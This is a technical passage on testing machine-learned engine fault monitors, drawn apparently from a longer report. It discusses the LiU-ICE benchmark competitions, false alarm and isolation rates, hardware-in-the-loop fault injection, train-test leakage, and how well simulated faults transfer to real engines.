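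The method is well established for fault-tolerant computers. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) linked the results of injected faults to the way faults occur in operation. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) developed confidence limits, including Bayesian ones, for stratified tests. Stratification makes better use of a small number of tests, but it assumes that the list of faults is complete, the failure rates are right and the tests within each group represent what happens in the field. A kind of fault missing from the list gets a weight of zero.

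#### Physical worst cases

Sometimes a physical argument about one difficult case can replace a large sample. The airflow monitor, for example, has a limit of 5 grams per second. A sensor that reads 15 percent low produces a gap of 0.15 times the true flow. If the model is never wrong by more than 3 grams per second, the monitor will detect this drift at any flow above (5 + 3) ÷ 0.15, or about 53 grams per second. A larger downward drift produces a larger gap, so the monitor will also detect any such drift at those flows. Engineers would still test a few cases near the boundary, mainly to check the reasoning.

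The argument depends on the figure of 3 grams per second. If the airflow model is itself learned, that figure is a claim about how the model behaves in all the conditions the vehicle will meet, and it needs its own evidence. Healthy drives can supply that evidence and are far easier to collect than faulty ones. The argument does not apply to a classifier that goes straight from raw signals to a diagnosis, because larger faults are not necessarily easier for it to detect. It might detect drifts of 10 and 20 percent but miss one of 15 percent because no training example resembled it.

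## What engine-bench experiments have found

The LiU-ICE benchmark from Linköping University in Sweden, the source of the 23 fault realisations in earlier sections, tests learned monitors on faults and driving conditions absent from their training data. Research teams competed on it in 2024 and 2025. Most of the monitors detected the majority of faults, but several gave false alarms on more than a third of the healthy data or usually named the wrong component. The monitor that won in 2025 gave no false alarms on the data its developers had, but it reported a fault for 91 percent of the healthy data from a new driving cycle.

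### The engine and its faults

The engine is a turbocharged petrol engine from Volvo Cars. On the test bench, a simulated vehicle and driver make it follow the WLTP, a standard driving cycle that begins with urban driving and ends on the highway. The dataset contains ten signals, sampled 20 times a second. Eight come from sensors: airflow, throttle position, engine speed, intake manifold pressure, and the pressure and temperature of both the intercooler and the surrounding air. The other two are the engine computer's commands for the amount of fuel and the position of the wastegate, which controls the turbocharger. Production cars already have these signals, as Jung and colleagues point out, so a monitor that uses them needs no extra hardware.

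Three of the four fault types affect sensors: the air-mass-flow sensor, the intercooler pressure sensor and the intake manifold pressure sensor. The experimenters scale the sensor's reading inside the engine computer, which then controls the engine using the wrong value. The fault therefore changes how the engine runs, as it would in a car. The fourth is a physical leak, which they create by opening a valve on the intake manifold. Every fault starts about two minutes into a drive and lasts until the end.

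For the 2024 competition, the organisers gave each team one healthy drive and seven faulty ones. They kept one healthy drive and 16 faulty ones for the test.

| Fault | Sizes in the training data | Sizes only in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Intercooler pressure sensor | −10%, +10% | −20%, −15%, −5%, +5%, +15% |
| Manifold pressure sensor | −20%, −10% | −15%, −5%, +5%, +10%, +15% |
| Air-mass-flow sensor | +5%, +10% | −20%, −15%, −10%, −5%, +15% |
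| Manifold leak | 6 mm | 4 mm |

The training data contained no examples of the flow sensor reading low or the manifold pressure sensor reading high. The drifting flow sensor from the first section, with f = −0.15, would therefore have been a new fault for every monitor in the competition, although each had been trained on two other faults in the same sensor.

### Six monitors on the same engine

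*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares the six solutions. The rates below are averages over the test drives. "Correct isolation" is the share of correct detections in which the monitor ranked the true fault first.

| Solution | Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residuals from 13 small models, then two classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
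| 2 | Four simple formulas with constantly updated coefficients | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | Comparison of short stretches of data with stored examples | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | Neuro-fuzzy models and a rule that requires repeated alarms | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | Deep neural network trained to classify faults | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | Autoencoders combined with classifiers | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

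The detection rates are fairly similar, but the false alarm rates range from zero to nearly 70 percent. A high detection rate is of little use if the monitor also reports faults most of the time in a healthy engine. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough figure for how often a monitor both detected a fault and named it correctly, which is about 71 percent for Solution 2, 66 percent for Solution 4 and 33 percent for Solution 5.

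#### What the two best monitors did differently

A team from the University of Bergamo built Solution 2 from formulas much simpler than a neural network. One of them estimates intercooler pressure p from throttle position u:

p = a + bu + cu².

An algorithm re-estimates a, b and c with every new sample, giving older samples less and less weight. In a healthy engine, a and c stay within their usual range. A fault in the intercooler pressure sensor moves them outside it, while the other three faults have little effect on them. The coefficients of the other formulas react to different combinations of faults, so the pattern of changes indicates which component is faulty, as in a fault signature matrix.

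The monitor uses a method from Lundgren and Jung to decide whether the coefficients have left their familiar range. The method is an example of open-set classification, which means that the classifier can conclude that data belong to none of the classes it knows. It divides the coefficients' history into batches of 300 samples, or 15 seconds, and fits a normal distribution to each. It then measures how far a new batch lies from the most similar stored one. For a single coefficient with the same standard deviation σ in both batches, the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

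distance = d² ÷ 2σ²,

where d is the difference between the two averages. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5, and a shift of three gives 4.5. With a limit of 2, the monitor would ignore the small shift and react to the large one.

With the weights the team chose, the coefficients mainly reflect the last 50 seconds in one formula and nearly the last three minutes in the others. This slow updating smooths out brief disturbances but delays detection, so some of the 17 percent of faulty data that Solution 2 missed may come from faults it detected late.

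Its false alarm rate of zero is encouraging but comes from only one complete healthy drive and the first two minutes of 16 others. With no false alarms in 17 drives, the zero-miss bound from the previous section still allows for false alarms on up to 16 percent of drives.

Solution 4, from a team led by researchers at Islamic Azad University in Iran, uses models that combine neural networks with fuzzy rules. It reports a fault only after more than six alarms, which must cover over 70 percent of the samples since the first alarm. On the faulty training drives, it detected the fault in 4 to 39 seconds. Its isolation rate of 68 percent understates its usefulness, because when it failed to identify a fault it generally answered "unknown". A technician then has to spend more time on the diagnosis but isn't led to replace a healthy sensor.

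#### Why the others gave so many false alarms

The organisers think the weather was probably the cause. An engine's behaviour depends on the pressure and temperature of the surrounding air, which differed between drives. A network trained on only one healthy drive can learn about other days' conditions only from the faulty drives, so it may classify a healthy engine on a different day as faulty.

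The results for Solution 6 fit this explanation. In 21 of the 25 drives, Solution 6 gave more than 90 percent of the healthy samples the same verdict, whether right or wrong. Something that stays constant during a drive and changes between drives, such as air pressure, would produce this pattern. But most of these drives contain only two minutes of healthy data, and samples recorded so close together are similar anyway, so the pattern does not prove the explanation. Running the same healthy cycle at several temperatures and pressures would test it directly.

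It is also unclear how widespread the false alarms were within a drive. Jung and colleagues write that all six solutions performed well on the complete healthy test drive. If so, the high averages come almost entirely from the first two minutes of the faulty drives. The problem would then be narrower than a rate of 69.5 percent suggests, but still serious, because it could affect the start of every trip. However, this account does not fit the Solution 6 team's own results, in which its monitor misclassified one of the two healthy drives completely.

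#### Why they named the wrong fault

Fault isolation got worse as fault sizes differed more from those in the training data. The drop was greater for the manifold pressure and flow sensors than for the intercooler sensor. The organisers attribute this to the training data, which included both high and low readings for the intercooler sensor but errors in only one direction for each of the other two.

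Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology, who built Solution 1, found the same problem. Her classifiers use the signs of the residuals, and some of those signs flip when a sensor reads low instead of high. For the manifold pressure sensor, isolation worked when the test fault had the same direction as the training faults and was poor when it did not. A team that knows a sensor can err both ways can fairly easily add an artificial fault in the missing direction, though artificial faults may not be good enough.

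She also repeated the training ten times on the same data and got considerably different results, because the trained network depends on the random values training starts from. Each score in the competition therefore describes only one trained copy of a monitor. A manufacturer that retrains its network after a small change to the data cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

#### The teams' own tests

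Before the competition, the teams estimated how well their monitors would do. Their estimates depended heavily on which data they held back for testing, as in the bearing experiments of Vieira and colleagues.

The Solution 5 team sampled its training and test sets from the whole dataset, which put nearly identical moments from one drive in both. Its isolation accuracy was between 80 and 99.6 percent in its own tests but 37.2 percent in the competition, and its false alarm rate rose from between 8 and 16 percent to 69.5 percent. Sztyber-Betley held back the last fifth of every drive for testing, which still left the same fault realisations in both sets. Her isolation accuracy fell from 82.5 to 50.1 percent.

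The Bergamo team left one complete drive out of training at a time. On the seven faulty drives, its monitor was correct about 90 percent of the time on average, compared with roughly 71 percent in the competition. Some drop was likely because the definitions differ slightly between the two tests and the competition included new fault sizes. Still, leaving out whole drives gave the most realistic forecast of the three. It overestimated false alarms. When the team left out the healthy drive, the monitor was wrong on 9 percent of it, probably because there was no other complete healthy drive to train it on.

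### The 2025 winner

The second competition was part of DX 2025, a conference on fault diagnosis. This time teams could train on the faults that had been secret in 2024. Pill, Jung and colleagues, in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, warned them that the new secret data might come from other driving cycles. The rules also defined the rates explicitly as shares of samples, and combined them into a score:

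score = ((1 − false alarm rate) + detection rate + isolation accuracy) ÷ 3.

Isolation accuracy here is the average probability the monitor assigns to the true fault after correctly detecting a fault. A monitor that never reports anything scores 33 percent.

*Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning method, which came from Vanderbilt University. The method first looks for unfamiliar data, then checks whether they persist, and only then tries to identify the fault.

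#### Detecting a fault

The first step uses an autoencoder trained only on the two complete healthy drives. It reconstructs the current sample from the latest five, which cover a quarter of a second, and a large reconstruction error counts as a possible fault.

The team gave the autoencoder seven of the ten signals, leaving out ambient temperature, ambient pressure and intercooler temperature because they were hard to reconstruct and made detection worse. These three signals differed even between the two healthy drives. Removing them stops the network from reporting a change in the weather as a fault, but the weather still affects the remaining signals, and the network no longer has the information to allow for it.

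The team used the largest reconstruction errors in the healthy drives as starting limits, then adjusted them to get the best results on 16 of the 23 faulty drives. The complete detector therefore relies on examples of faults, even though the network needs none.

The autoencoder alone gave too many false alarms, so the team added a persistence filter. The filter checks the last 140 samples, or seven seconds, and reports a fault if the autoencoder has flagged at least 80 percent of them. The monitor therefore needs at least 112 flagged samples, or 5.6 seconds, to react. Once the filter reports a fault, it keeps reporting it until the end of the drive.

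This design assumes that faults are permanent, as they all are in the benchmark. A badly crimped wire, like the one GM found behind code P0101, may lose contact for only a second or two at a time. A two-second interruption by itself produces at most 40 flagged samples, far short of 112, so the filter would reject it as noise. If an interruption lasted long enough to get through, the filter would keep reporting a fault after the contact had recovered.

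#### Finding the component

For isolation, the team used structural analysis, which looks only at which variables appear in which equations. Consider four equations from the air path:

- The flow sensor's reading equals the true airflow.
- The manifold pressure sensor's reading equals the true manifold pressure.
- The speed sensor's reading equals the true engine speed.
- The airflow depends on manifold pressure and engine speed.

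The four equations contain three unknowns: airflow, pressure and speed. The extra equation makes it possible to calculate the airflow from the other two sensors and compare it with the airflow sensor's reading. These equations form a minimally over-determined set, meaning that it has exactly one more equation than unknowns and contains no smaller set with that property. None of them involves the intercooler, so in theory a faulty intercooler pressure sensor cannot affect the comparison.

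The engine model contains hundreds of such sets. The team chose four that together should tell all the known faults apart, and trained a small neural network for each, using fault-free data. The networks learn the relationships that the model doesn't specify, such as exactly how airflow depends on pressure and speed. According to the structural analysis, a leak should produce large residuals in two of the networks and leave the other two unaffected.

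Noise and the limited data made these patterns too unreliable. The team therefore passed the four residuals to another network, a classifier trained on labelled faults. If the classifier gives none of the four known faults a probability above 35 percent, the monitor outputs "unknown". Otherwise it reports the most probable fault with 100 percent confidence, because the competition's scoring rewards confident answers. A workshop or a safety assessor would need the classifier's original probability, which may be only 36 percent.

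#### Results on the supplied data

On the 23 faulty drives, the monitor detected 87 percent of the faulty samples and raised no false alarms. The detection rate was about the same on the seven drives that the team had not used for tuning (90 percent) as on the others (86 percent), so the monitor worked well for new fault sizes in the same driving cycle.

Since the filter never withdraws a report, the detection rate for each drive also shows how long detection took. The faulty part of a drive lasts about 28 minutes. The detection rate for the 4 mm leak was 14 percent, so the monitor needed about 24 minutes to detect it. It took about 15 minutes to detect a flow sensor reading 10 percent low and 11 minutes to detect a manifold pressure sensor reading 5 percent high. The monitor had detected all 23 faults by the end of the drives, so its detection rate counted by fault realisation is 100 percent.

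Neither figure would be adequate for a safety function with a time limit. If the monitor had to react within one minute, as in the battery example, it would have succeeded in only ten or eleven of the 23 drives. IFAC Safeprocess' *LiU-ICE Industrial Fault Diagnosis Benchmark*, the announcement for the 2024 competition, listed time to detection among its criteria, but the 2025 score includes it only indirectly, through the share of samples.

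The false alarm rate of zero has a weaker basis than the detection rate. The team used both complete healthy drives for training, so the only other healthy data were the first two minutes of each faulty drive, about 46 minutes in all. About 32 of those minutes came from drives that the team had used to tune the limits and the filter.

Isolation accuracy averaged 73.8 percent on data the classifier had seen in training, but even on that data it could hardly recognise a leak. For the 6 mm leak, it gave an average probability of 35 percent to a leak and 31 percent to a flow sensor fault. For the 4 mm leak, the two probabilities were almost equal. The two faults look similar because a leak lets in air that the flow sensor has not measured. A technician following this monitor might well replace the sensor when the actual fault is a hole in the manifold.

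#### A new driving cycle

The organisers then tested the monitor on city driving. The sensor faults had the same sizes as before, and there were no leaks.

| Test data | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Isolation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 91.3% | – | – |
| Intercooler pressure sensor fault | 39.3% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Manifold pressure sensor fault | 38.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Air-mass-flow sensor fault | 73.1% | 100% | 60.7% |
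| Average as published | 52.6% | 100% | 66.2% |

The published average false alarm rate is 52.6 percent, but the plain mean of the four rates is 60.6 percent. The published figure would fit an average over individual drives if only about one in nineteen was healthy. Coursey and colleagues do not explain the weighting. The first row is the most informative for a car owner because most cars are healthy on most trips.

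The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor can recognise faults. In many cases, the monitor was already reporting a fault before one occurred, and the persistence filter kept that report active, so the fault counted as detected.

Because the filter cannot withdraw a report, the false alarm rate of 91.3 percent is also hard to interpret. If the healthy test data came from a single drive, one false alarm 8.7 percent of the way through would produce that rate, and the autoencoder could have behaved normally for the rest of the drive. A filter that could withdraw its report might have had a much lower rate on the same data. But the lamp would have come on with either filter, so the false alarm rate counted by drive would be 100 percent for both.

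This happens because the autoencoder cannot distinguish a fault from healthy driving that it has not seen before. The team suggests retraining it on the new cycle but recognises that the next unfamiliar cycle would cause the same problem. The team also suggests continual learning, in which the network keeps adapting while in use, but this raises other problems for approval.

The change affected the isolation networks less. For the same three fault types, isolation accuracy fell from 77.6 to 66.2 percent. These networks learn specific relationships, such as the one between airflow, pressure and speed, which change less between highway and city than the overall pattern of driving does. Building more physics into the detector might therefore help too, but the competition did not test such a detector.

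The monitor still ranked first, with a score of 71.2 percent against 60.5 percent for the runner-up. A false alarm rate of 52.6 percent lowers the score by only about 18 points out of 100, but no manufacturer would accept that many false alarms in a production car.

### Residuals learned from healthy data

Researchers at Linköping had been developing the approach behind the winner's isolation networks for several years. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019), Daniel Jung built physical knowledge into the structure of neural networks so that their residuals could indicate the location of a fault missing from the training data.

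Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, developed grey-box networks for the engine's air path. A grey-box network follows the structure of the physical equations and learns the parts that engineers do not know. For example, engineers know that manifold pressure rises when more air flows in than out, so they can fix that connection and let the network learn the size of the flows. The open-set classification that the Bergamo team later used came from the same research group, and Lundgren and Jung published it in a journal in 2022.

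The theory behind these residuals does not always hold for neural networks. Sztyber-Betley first tried to base her 2024 solution on structural analysis but gave up. She found that several sets of equations used the same sensors but were supposed to react to different faults. Training a network only on those sensor signals does not determine which set it represents. Networks also learn any correlations that improve their predictions, even ones that don't match the physical connections in the model. A residual that should not respond to a faulty intercooler sensor may then react to it, and the fault isolation will be wrong.

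Mohammadi, Krysander and Jung proposed a partial remedy in 2025. A drive with a faulty intercooler sensor still counts as healthy for a network unrelated to the intercooler, so engineers can add it to that network's training data. This exposes the network to more operating conditions and trains it not to respond to the fault. The Bergamo team used a very similar method. This approach makes better use of a few labelled faults, although each added drive still needs the right label.

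#### Knowing when not to decide

The 2025 work also tried to make monitors abstain in unfamiliar conditions. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, by Mohammadi, Krysander, Jung and Frisk, takes this further with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting values. Each network predicts a signal and also estimates the variance of its own error. The total variance is

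total variance = average of the estimated variances + variance of the predictions.

The average of the estimated variances measures noise, which more training data would not remove. The variance of the predictions measures how much the networks disagree, and they tend to disagree when the data are unlike anything in their training.

Suppose five networks predict airflows of 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 grams per second, and each estimates a variance of 2. The variance of the predictions is 0.4, so the total variance is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.55. For a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the limit is 2.576 standard deviations, or about 4.0 grams per second. A sensor reading of 34 gives a residual of −6, so the monitor reports a fault. Now suppose the predictions are 30, 38, 41, 44 and 47. Their average is still 40, but their variance is 34. A monitor set to abstain whenever this variance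 exceeds 1 would abstain here.

The team tested the two ideas separately on the LiU-ICE engine. It trained the networks and set the limits using healthy data only.

| Decision rule | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 2.5% | 34.6% |
| Fixed limit, abstains when the networks disagree | 2.3% | 37.0% |
| Limit adapts to the estimated variance | 0.5% | 35.9% |
| Adaptive limit, abstains when the networks disagree | 0.5% | 38.4% |

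Almost all the reduction in false alarms came from the adaptive limit. Abstaining hardly reduced them further, and it increased the share of faulty data in which the monitor detected no fault, because a fault can itself make the data unfamiliar and the monitor then disregards evidence of that fault. Abstaining did help with fault isolation, since fewer residuals reacted to faults that should not have affected them.

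Combining both ideas on a second system, the equipment that injects urea into a heavy truck's exhaust, reduced false alarms from 15.0 to 3.7 percent, but missed detections rose from 36.5 to 50.9 percent. The experiment is useful because the experimenters created faults by fitting partly blocked components in a workshop, which is closer to a real fault than multiplying a signal in software.

The Linköping method's missed detection rate of 38 percent is not comparable with the Vanderbilt monitor's 13 percent on the supplied data, because Vanderbilt's persistence filter counts every sample after the first report as a detection, while the Linköping method evaluates each sample separately. Vanderbilt also tuned its limits on labelled faults. A developer with no faulty data can expect something closer to the Linköping result, at least until adding a filter. The Linköping false alarm rate was low,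 but the healthy test data followed the same driving cycle as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether the adaptive limit would also have kept false alarms low on the city drive.

### From one engine to a fleet

The great advantage of a bench is that the experimenters know when each fault began and how large it was. They can also give the same data to every team. This makes a bench good at finding weaknesses. If a monitor gives false alarms on a healthy engine in city driving, uncertain labels cannot explain them, and the manufacturer learns about the problem before selling any cars.

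Good results are harder to extend to a fleet. All the LiU-ICE data come from one engine, so they cannot be used to test how variation between engines or 200,000 kilometres of wear affects a monitor. A monitor could pass every LiU-ICE test and still flag a slightly different throttle in another car as a fault. Testing on a second engine of the same type would be valuable, much like Ford's final misfire test on a different vehicle.

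The sensor faults are also unusually simple. Each starts abruptly and multiplies every reading by the same number. A dirty flow sensor may instead lose accuracy gradually, respond more slowly or read low only at high airflow. Some monitors could perform better on such faults than on the bench faults, but one that depends on a sudden change might miss them altogether. The benchmark engine is also always healthy for the first two minutes, whereas in a real car the fault is often already present when the engine starts.

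The experimenters chose the fault sizes at regular intervals, and nobody knows how often each size occurs on the road. The 87 percent from the 2025 competition is therefore an average over the chosen experiments. Converting it to a detection rate for a fleet would require knowing how often each fault and size occurs.

The competitions provide the least evidence about unknown faults. All six monitors in 2024 could output "unknown", but every fault in the test belonged to one of the four known types, so the organisers could only measure how often a monitor wrongly labelled a known fault "unknown". A developer could get some evidence from the existing data by removing all the leaks from the training set and checking whether the monitor classifies them as unknown or as sensor faults. That would test only one unfamiliar type, so it would not give a detection rate for all possible engine faults.

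After the 2024 competition, its organisers announced plans to add more driving cycles and new fault scenarios to the LiU-ICE benchmark. LiU-ICE was again one of three benchmarks in the 2026 round, according to DX Competition's *DXC'26*. Jung's (2025) *Final report for project "Hybrid Methods for Fault Diagnosis and Prognostics"* lists a 2026 journal article, written with Theodor Westny, that applies ensembles of learned residuals to unknown faults.

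## What simulated faults can show

Simulation gives engineers as many labelled faults as they want, including ones too dangerous to create on an engine bench. A monitor's score on those faults shows how well it handles the kinds of fault that engineers thought to simulate, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the monitor handles faults in real cars. Accuracy has often dropped when researchers trained models on simulated faults and tested them on real ones.

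### A real control unit in a simulated car

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects a real control unit to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle. The simulator calculates the engine speed, for example, and sends it to the control unit as a sensor signal. The control unit sends back throttle and fuel commands, the simulator calculates how the engine would respond, and the loop continues in real time.

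Engineers inject a fault by changing a signal as it passes between the simulator and the control unit. Suppose the simulated driver presses the accelerator to 40 percent and the engineers add 10 percentage points to the signal. The control unit receives 50 percent and opens the throttle further, the simulated car speeds up, and the simulated driver eases off. The fault spreads through the other signals much as it would on the road. If the engineers had added the 10 points to a finished recording, no other signal would have changed.

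Simulated faults are labelled when they are injected, so no technician has to diagnose them afterwards. In *Machine Learning-based Intelligent Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Real-Time Validation Process*, a dissertation at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, Abboush (2024) defines each injection by its type, location and time, and those three settings are the label.

*Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, 2026) describes 50 recordings made with this method over two driving cycles. Eighteen contain one of nine fault types, such as a stuck reading, a delay or a slow drift, and 30 contain two faults at once. Only two contain no fault, so the dataset is of little use for measuring false alarms.

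The labels describe the injected fault exactly, but not its effect on the car. When the team made the accelerator signal drop out, the car's speed and engine speed looked normal at first, then fluctuated strongly from 75 seconds into the drive. A monitor that used only those two speeds would be penalised for failing to detect the fault before it had affected them.

ISO 26262 accepts fault injection as a test method, and Abboush notes that it also strongly recommends hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing for software. Simulation lets testers study faults that would be too dangerous to create in public traffic, such as a disabled brake sensor. But the standard uses fault injection mainly to check the response to a specified fault, for instance whether a battery pack disconnects within 60 seconds when its current sensor reads 10 amps low. A learned classifier that passes at 10 amps may still fail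 at 12. Injected faults are also not a random sample of field faults, even though the standard accepts the method.

Unlike most experiments with recorded data, hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing can test the finished monitor on the processor that will run it. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of automated-driving tests at several companies, reported that a network may behave differently after they shrink and convert it for a vehicle computer.

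### The Clausthal experiments

Abboush's research group has published a series of learned models for HIL recordings. In *Machine Learning-assisted Test Records Analysis during the Real-Time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2025) report an average F1 score of 91.85 percent for known sensor faults. F1 combines the share of a model's fault reports that are correct with the share of faults it finds. For unknown faults, they sorted the data into groups and measured how compact and distinct the groups were. The grouping is useful for organising test results, but these measurements don't show what share of unknown faults the model detects.

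The scores were higher in Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026), *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*. One network classifies the type of fault (noise, a wrong scale or an offset) and another identifies the faulty sensor (accelerator pedal, steering angle or engine speed). Each has seven classes: healthy, three single faults and three pairs of faults. The recordings cover highway driving, city driving and lane changes, and some were made with a person using a steering wheel and pedals. The networks detect short patterns in 24 signals and track how they develop over time. They classified 97.4 percent of test windows correctly by location and 97.2 percent by type, compared with 74.5 percent and 85.7 percent for a simpler recurrent network.

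The "explainable" part estimates how much each signal contributes to the result. Keeping only the ten most important signals cut the location network's training time by three quarters and lowered its accuracy to 95.6 percent. One of the ten is the car's target acceleration, which normally comes from the driving scenario and which a sensor fault cannot change. The network may compare it with the car's actual motion, which would be sensible, but it may also use it to recognise part of a particular drive, which would not help on other drives.

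#### How the team divided the data

According to the paper, the team balanced the classes, cut the data into windows and then split the data into 70 percent for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing. The paper does not state whether the team assigned single windows, stretches of time or whole recordings to each part, or how many separate injections there were.

How the team split the data matters a great deal for the location network, because its windows are 500 samples long and start 10 samples apart, so neighbours share 98 percent of their data. If the team assigned windows at random, 91 percent of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and practically all share at least 90 percent of their samples with some training window. If it divided each recording by time, few windows overlap, but the same injected faults still appear in both the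 training and test sets. Assigning whole recordings to one set or the other would have prevented both problems, but the order of the steps makes it unlikely that the team did this.

It is less clear whether the type network's windows overlap. The paper lists 50-sample windows starting 100 samples apart, which would not overlap, but its summary of the network's layers shows 500-sample inputs, which would. Even without overlap, windows from one injection could be in both sets.

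Balancing may have added another link between the sets. For the location network, the team's search for the best settings chose SMOTE, a method that creates new examples by interpolation:

new sample = a + r × (b − a),

where a and b are similar samples of the same class and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If the engine speed is 2,000 revolutions per minute in a and 2,100 in b, an r of 0.3 gives 2,030. SMOTE raised every class to about 298,000 samples, so roughly 15 percent of the balanced data were interpolated. Some of those in the test set could be mixtures of samples that also shaped the training set. (Another table in the paper lists no resampling at all, so it is uncertain how much of this reached the final result.)

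Leakage is the most natural reading of the paper's method, although the paper does not prove that it occurred. The reported accuracy of 97.4 percent is best taken as accuracy on more data from the same recordings. The published figures are not enough to work out how far it would fall on new fault injections.

Two later papers from the group, both by Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), separate their data more carefully. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* gave language models labelled examples from seconds 15 to 25 of each run and tested them on seconds 30 to 45. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* separated whole recordings before cutting them into windows.

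| Separation of test data | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated, after cutting windows | Seven classes, by location | 97.4% of windows |
| Later part of the same runs | Five faults, non-urban driving | 69–73% of windows (larger models) |
| Whole recordings | Six faults | 81.6% of recordings (best models) |

The models and inputs also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from leakage. In the second row's experiment, several models scored 100 percent in highway and city driving, but there were only three possible faults on the highway and two in the city. The result in the last row is 31 correct out of 38, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 67 to 91 percent. All 38 recordings contained a fault, so that experiment couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

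### Test records and customers' cars

These models are meant to help engineers analyse test records during development. In the experiment with 38 recordings, an automatic check selected the drives in which the simulated car broke a safety requirement, and the language model then suggested which fault was responsible. If the suggestion is wrong, an engineer loses some time and can repeat the drive. A monitor in a customer's car must detect the fault by itself, often within a time limit, and an error may switch off a function or leave a danger undetected.

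The models also depend on information that exists only in the laboratory. The method tested on later parts of the same runs compares each suspicious window with a healthy run of the same drive, which is not available for a car on the road. The 24 signals in the explainable-diagnosis paper include the leakage flow in the fuel rail and the gas flow through the turbine, which a simulator calculates but production cars do not normally measure. The larger language models also took about three to seven seconds per window, which Abboush and colleagues consider more suitable for offline use. They write that performance on road and field data "remains to be verified".

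### Synthetic faults and circular tests

Engineers can also make fault data without a HIL rig by interpolating between examples, adding a fault formula to healthy recordings, or training a generative model, which learns patterns from examples and produces new ones. Kuiper, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults*, trained such a model on US Army vehicle data to forecast when a vehicle would develop its first fault. According to *Synthetic On-Board Diagnostics Data Generation and Evaluation for Vehicle Diagnostic Testing* (2025), synthetic data is useful because collecting real OBD data takes a long time and can expose sensitive information.

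Simulation adds no knowledge of faults that nobody has observed or modelled. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) points out that most methods for electric motors depend on either real fault data or an accurate model of the motor. A generative model that turns ten real manifold leaks into 10,000 synthetic ones may help with training, but the evidence for a claimed detection rate is still only ten real leaks.

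Testing on synthetic faults becomes circular when the same assumptions produced the training faults. Suppose a team multiplies healthy airflow readings by 0.85 for training and by 0.80 for testing. Within each set, the simulated sensor is wrong by the same percentage at every flow. The test therefore cannot show whether the monitor would detect a dirty sensor that reads low only at high flow.

In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) started from 217 healthy operating points of a 12-litre diesel engine and added five kinds of sensor fault: offsets, scaling errors, noise, intermittent zeros and readings capped at an upper limit. Their monitor examines 20 operating points at a time and may decline to give a diagnosis. They tested it at engine speeds absent from the training data and with fault sizes they had not used in development.

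It gave a diagnosis for 77.3 percent of the faulty groups, and 92.1 percent of those diagnoses named both the right sensor and the right fault type. Results varied widely by fault type, from almost 100 percent for noise to 63 percent for scaling errors. It also wrongly diagnosed a fault in 6.7 percent of healthy groups. The 31,500 faulty groups provide less evidence than the same number of independent groups would, because each test used only 31 operating points, so any two groups of 20 from the same test share at least nine of them.

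Dahiya and Gupta then tested the monitor on faults it had not been trained on: stuck readings, offsets that changed with engine load, and faults in two sensors at once. Although it could withhold a diagnosis, the monitor assigned one of its five familiar fault types to 90.2 to 98.5 percent of these groups. Some of these diagnoses might still lead a technician to the right sensor, for example if the monitor classified a load-dependent offset as an offset. But the team had set the threshold for giving a diagnosis so that at least 90 percent would be correct in training, and that safeguard did not carry over to other kinds of fault. These faults were also synthetic. Dahiya and Gupta tested no observed sensor failures and say that evaluation in vehicles requires them.

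### From simulated faults to real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart, and notes that one experiment can combine simulated and real parts. In a HIL test, the control software and its timing may be real while the engine, the driver and the fault are simulated. The Clausthal experiments used a prototyping computer instead of a production control unit, which made their setup one step further from a real car.

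The closest vehicle example concerns an electric drive motor. In *Simulation-Based Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kaufmann, Kozovsky and Wotawa (2024) simulated short circuits between turns of a motor winding, trained classifiers on the results and applied them to measurements from a real motor on a test bench. The simulated signals differed from the measured ones, and some faults were hard to tell apart. They therefore gave up on estimating how many turns had shorted and aimed only to identify the affected phase. An earlier monitor trained on bench measurements of the motor had detected faults with 99.8 percent accuracy above 800 revolutions per minute. Simulation was still useful because the most severe faults can destroy the motor on the bench.

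Karhinen, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven torsional vibration-based fault diagnosis of large internal combustion engines*, trained a network on simulated faults, varying the simulator's settings at random so that the network would not rely on any one version of the engine. On a real 20-cylinder gas engine with a single sensor on the flywheel, the network detected every faulty case and classified 95.7 percent of cases correctly. However, the real data contained only one fault condition, so the perfect detection rate is almost no evidence that the network would detect other faults.

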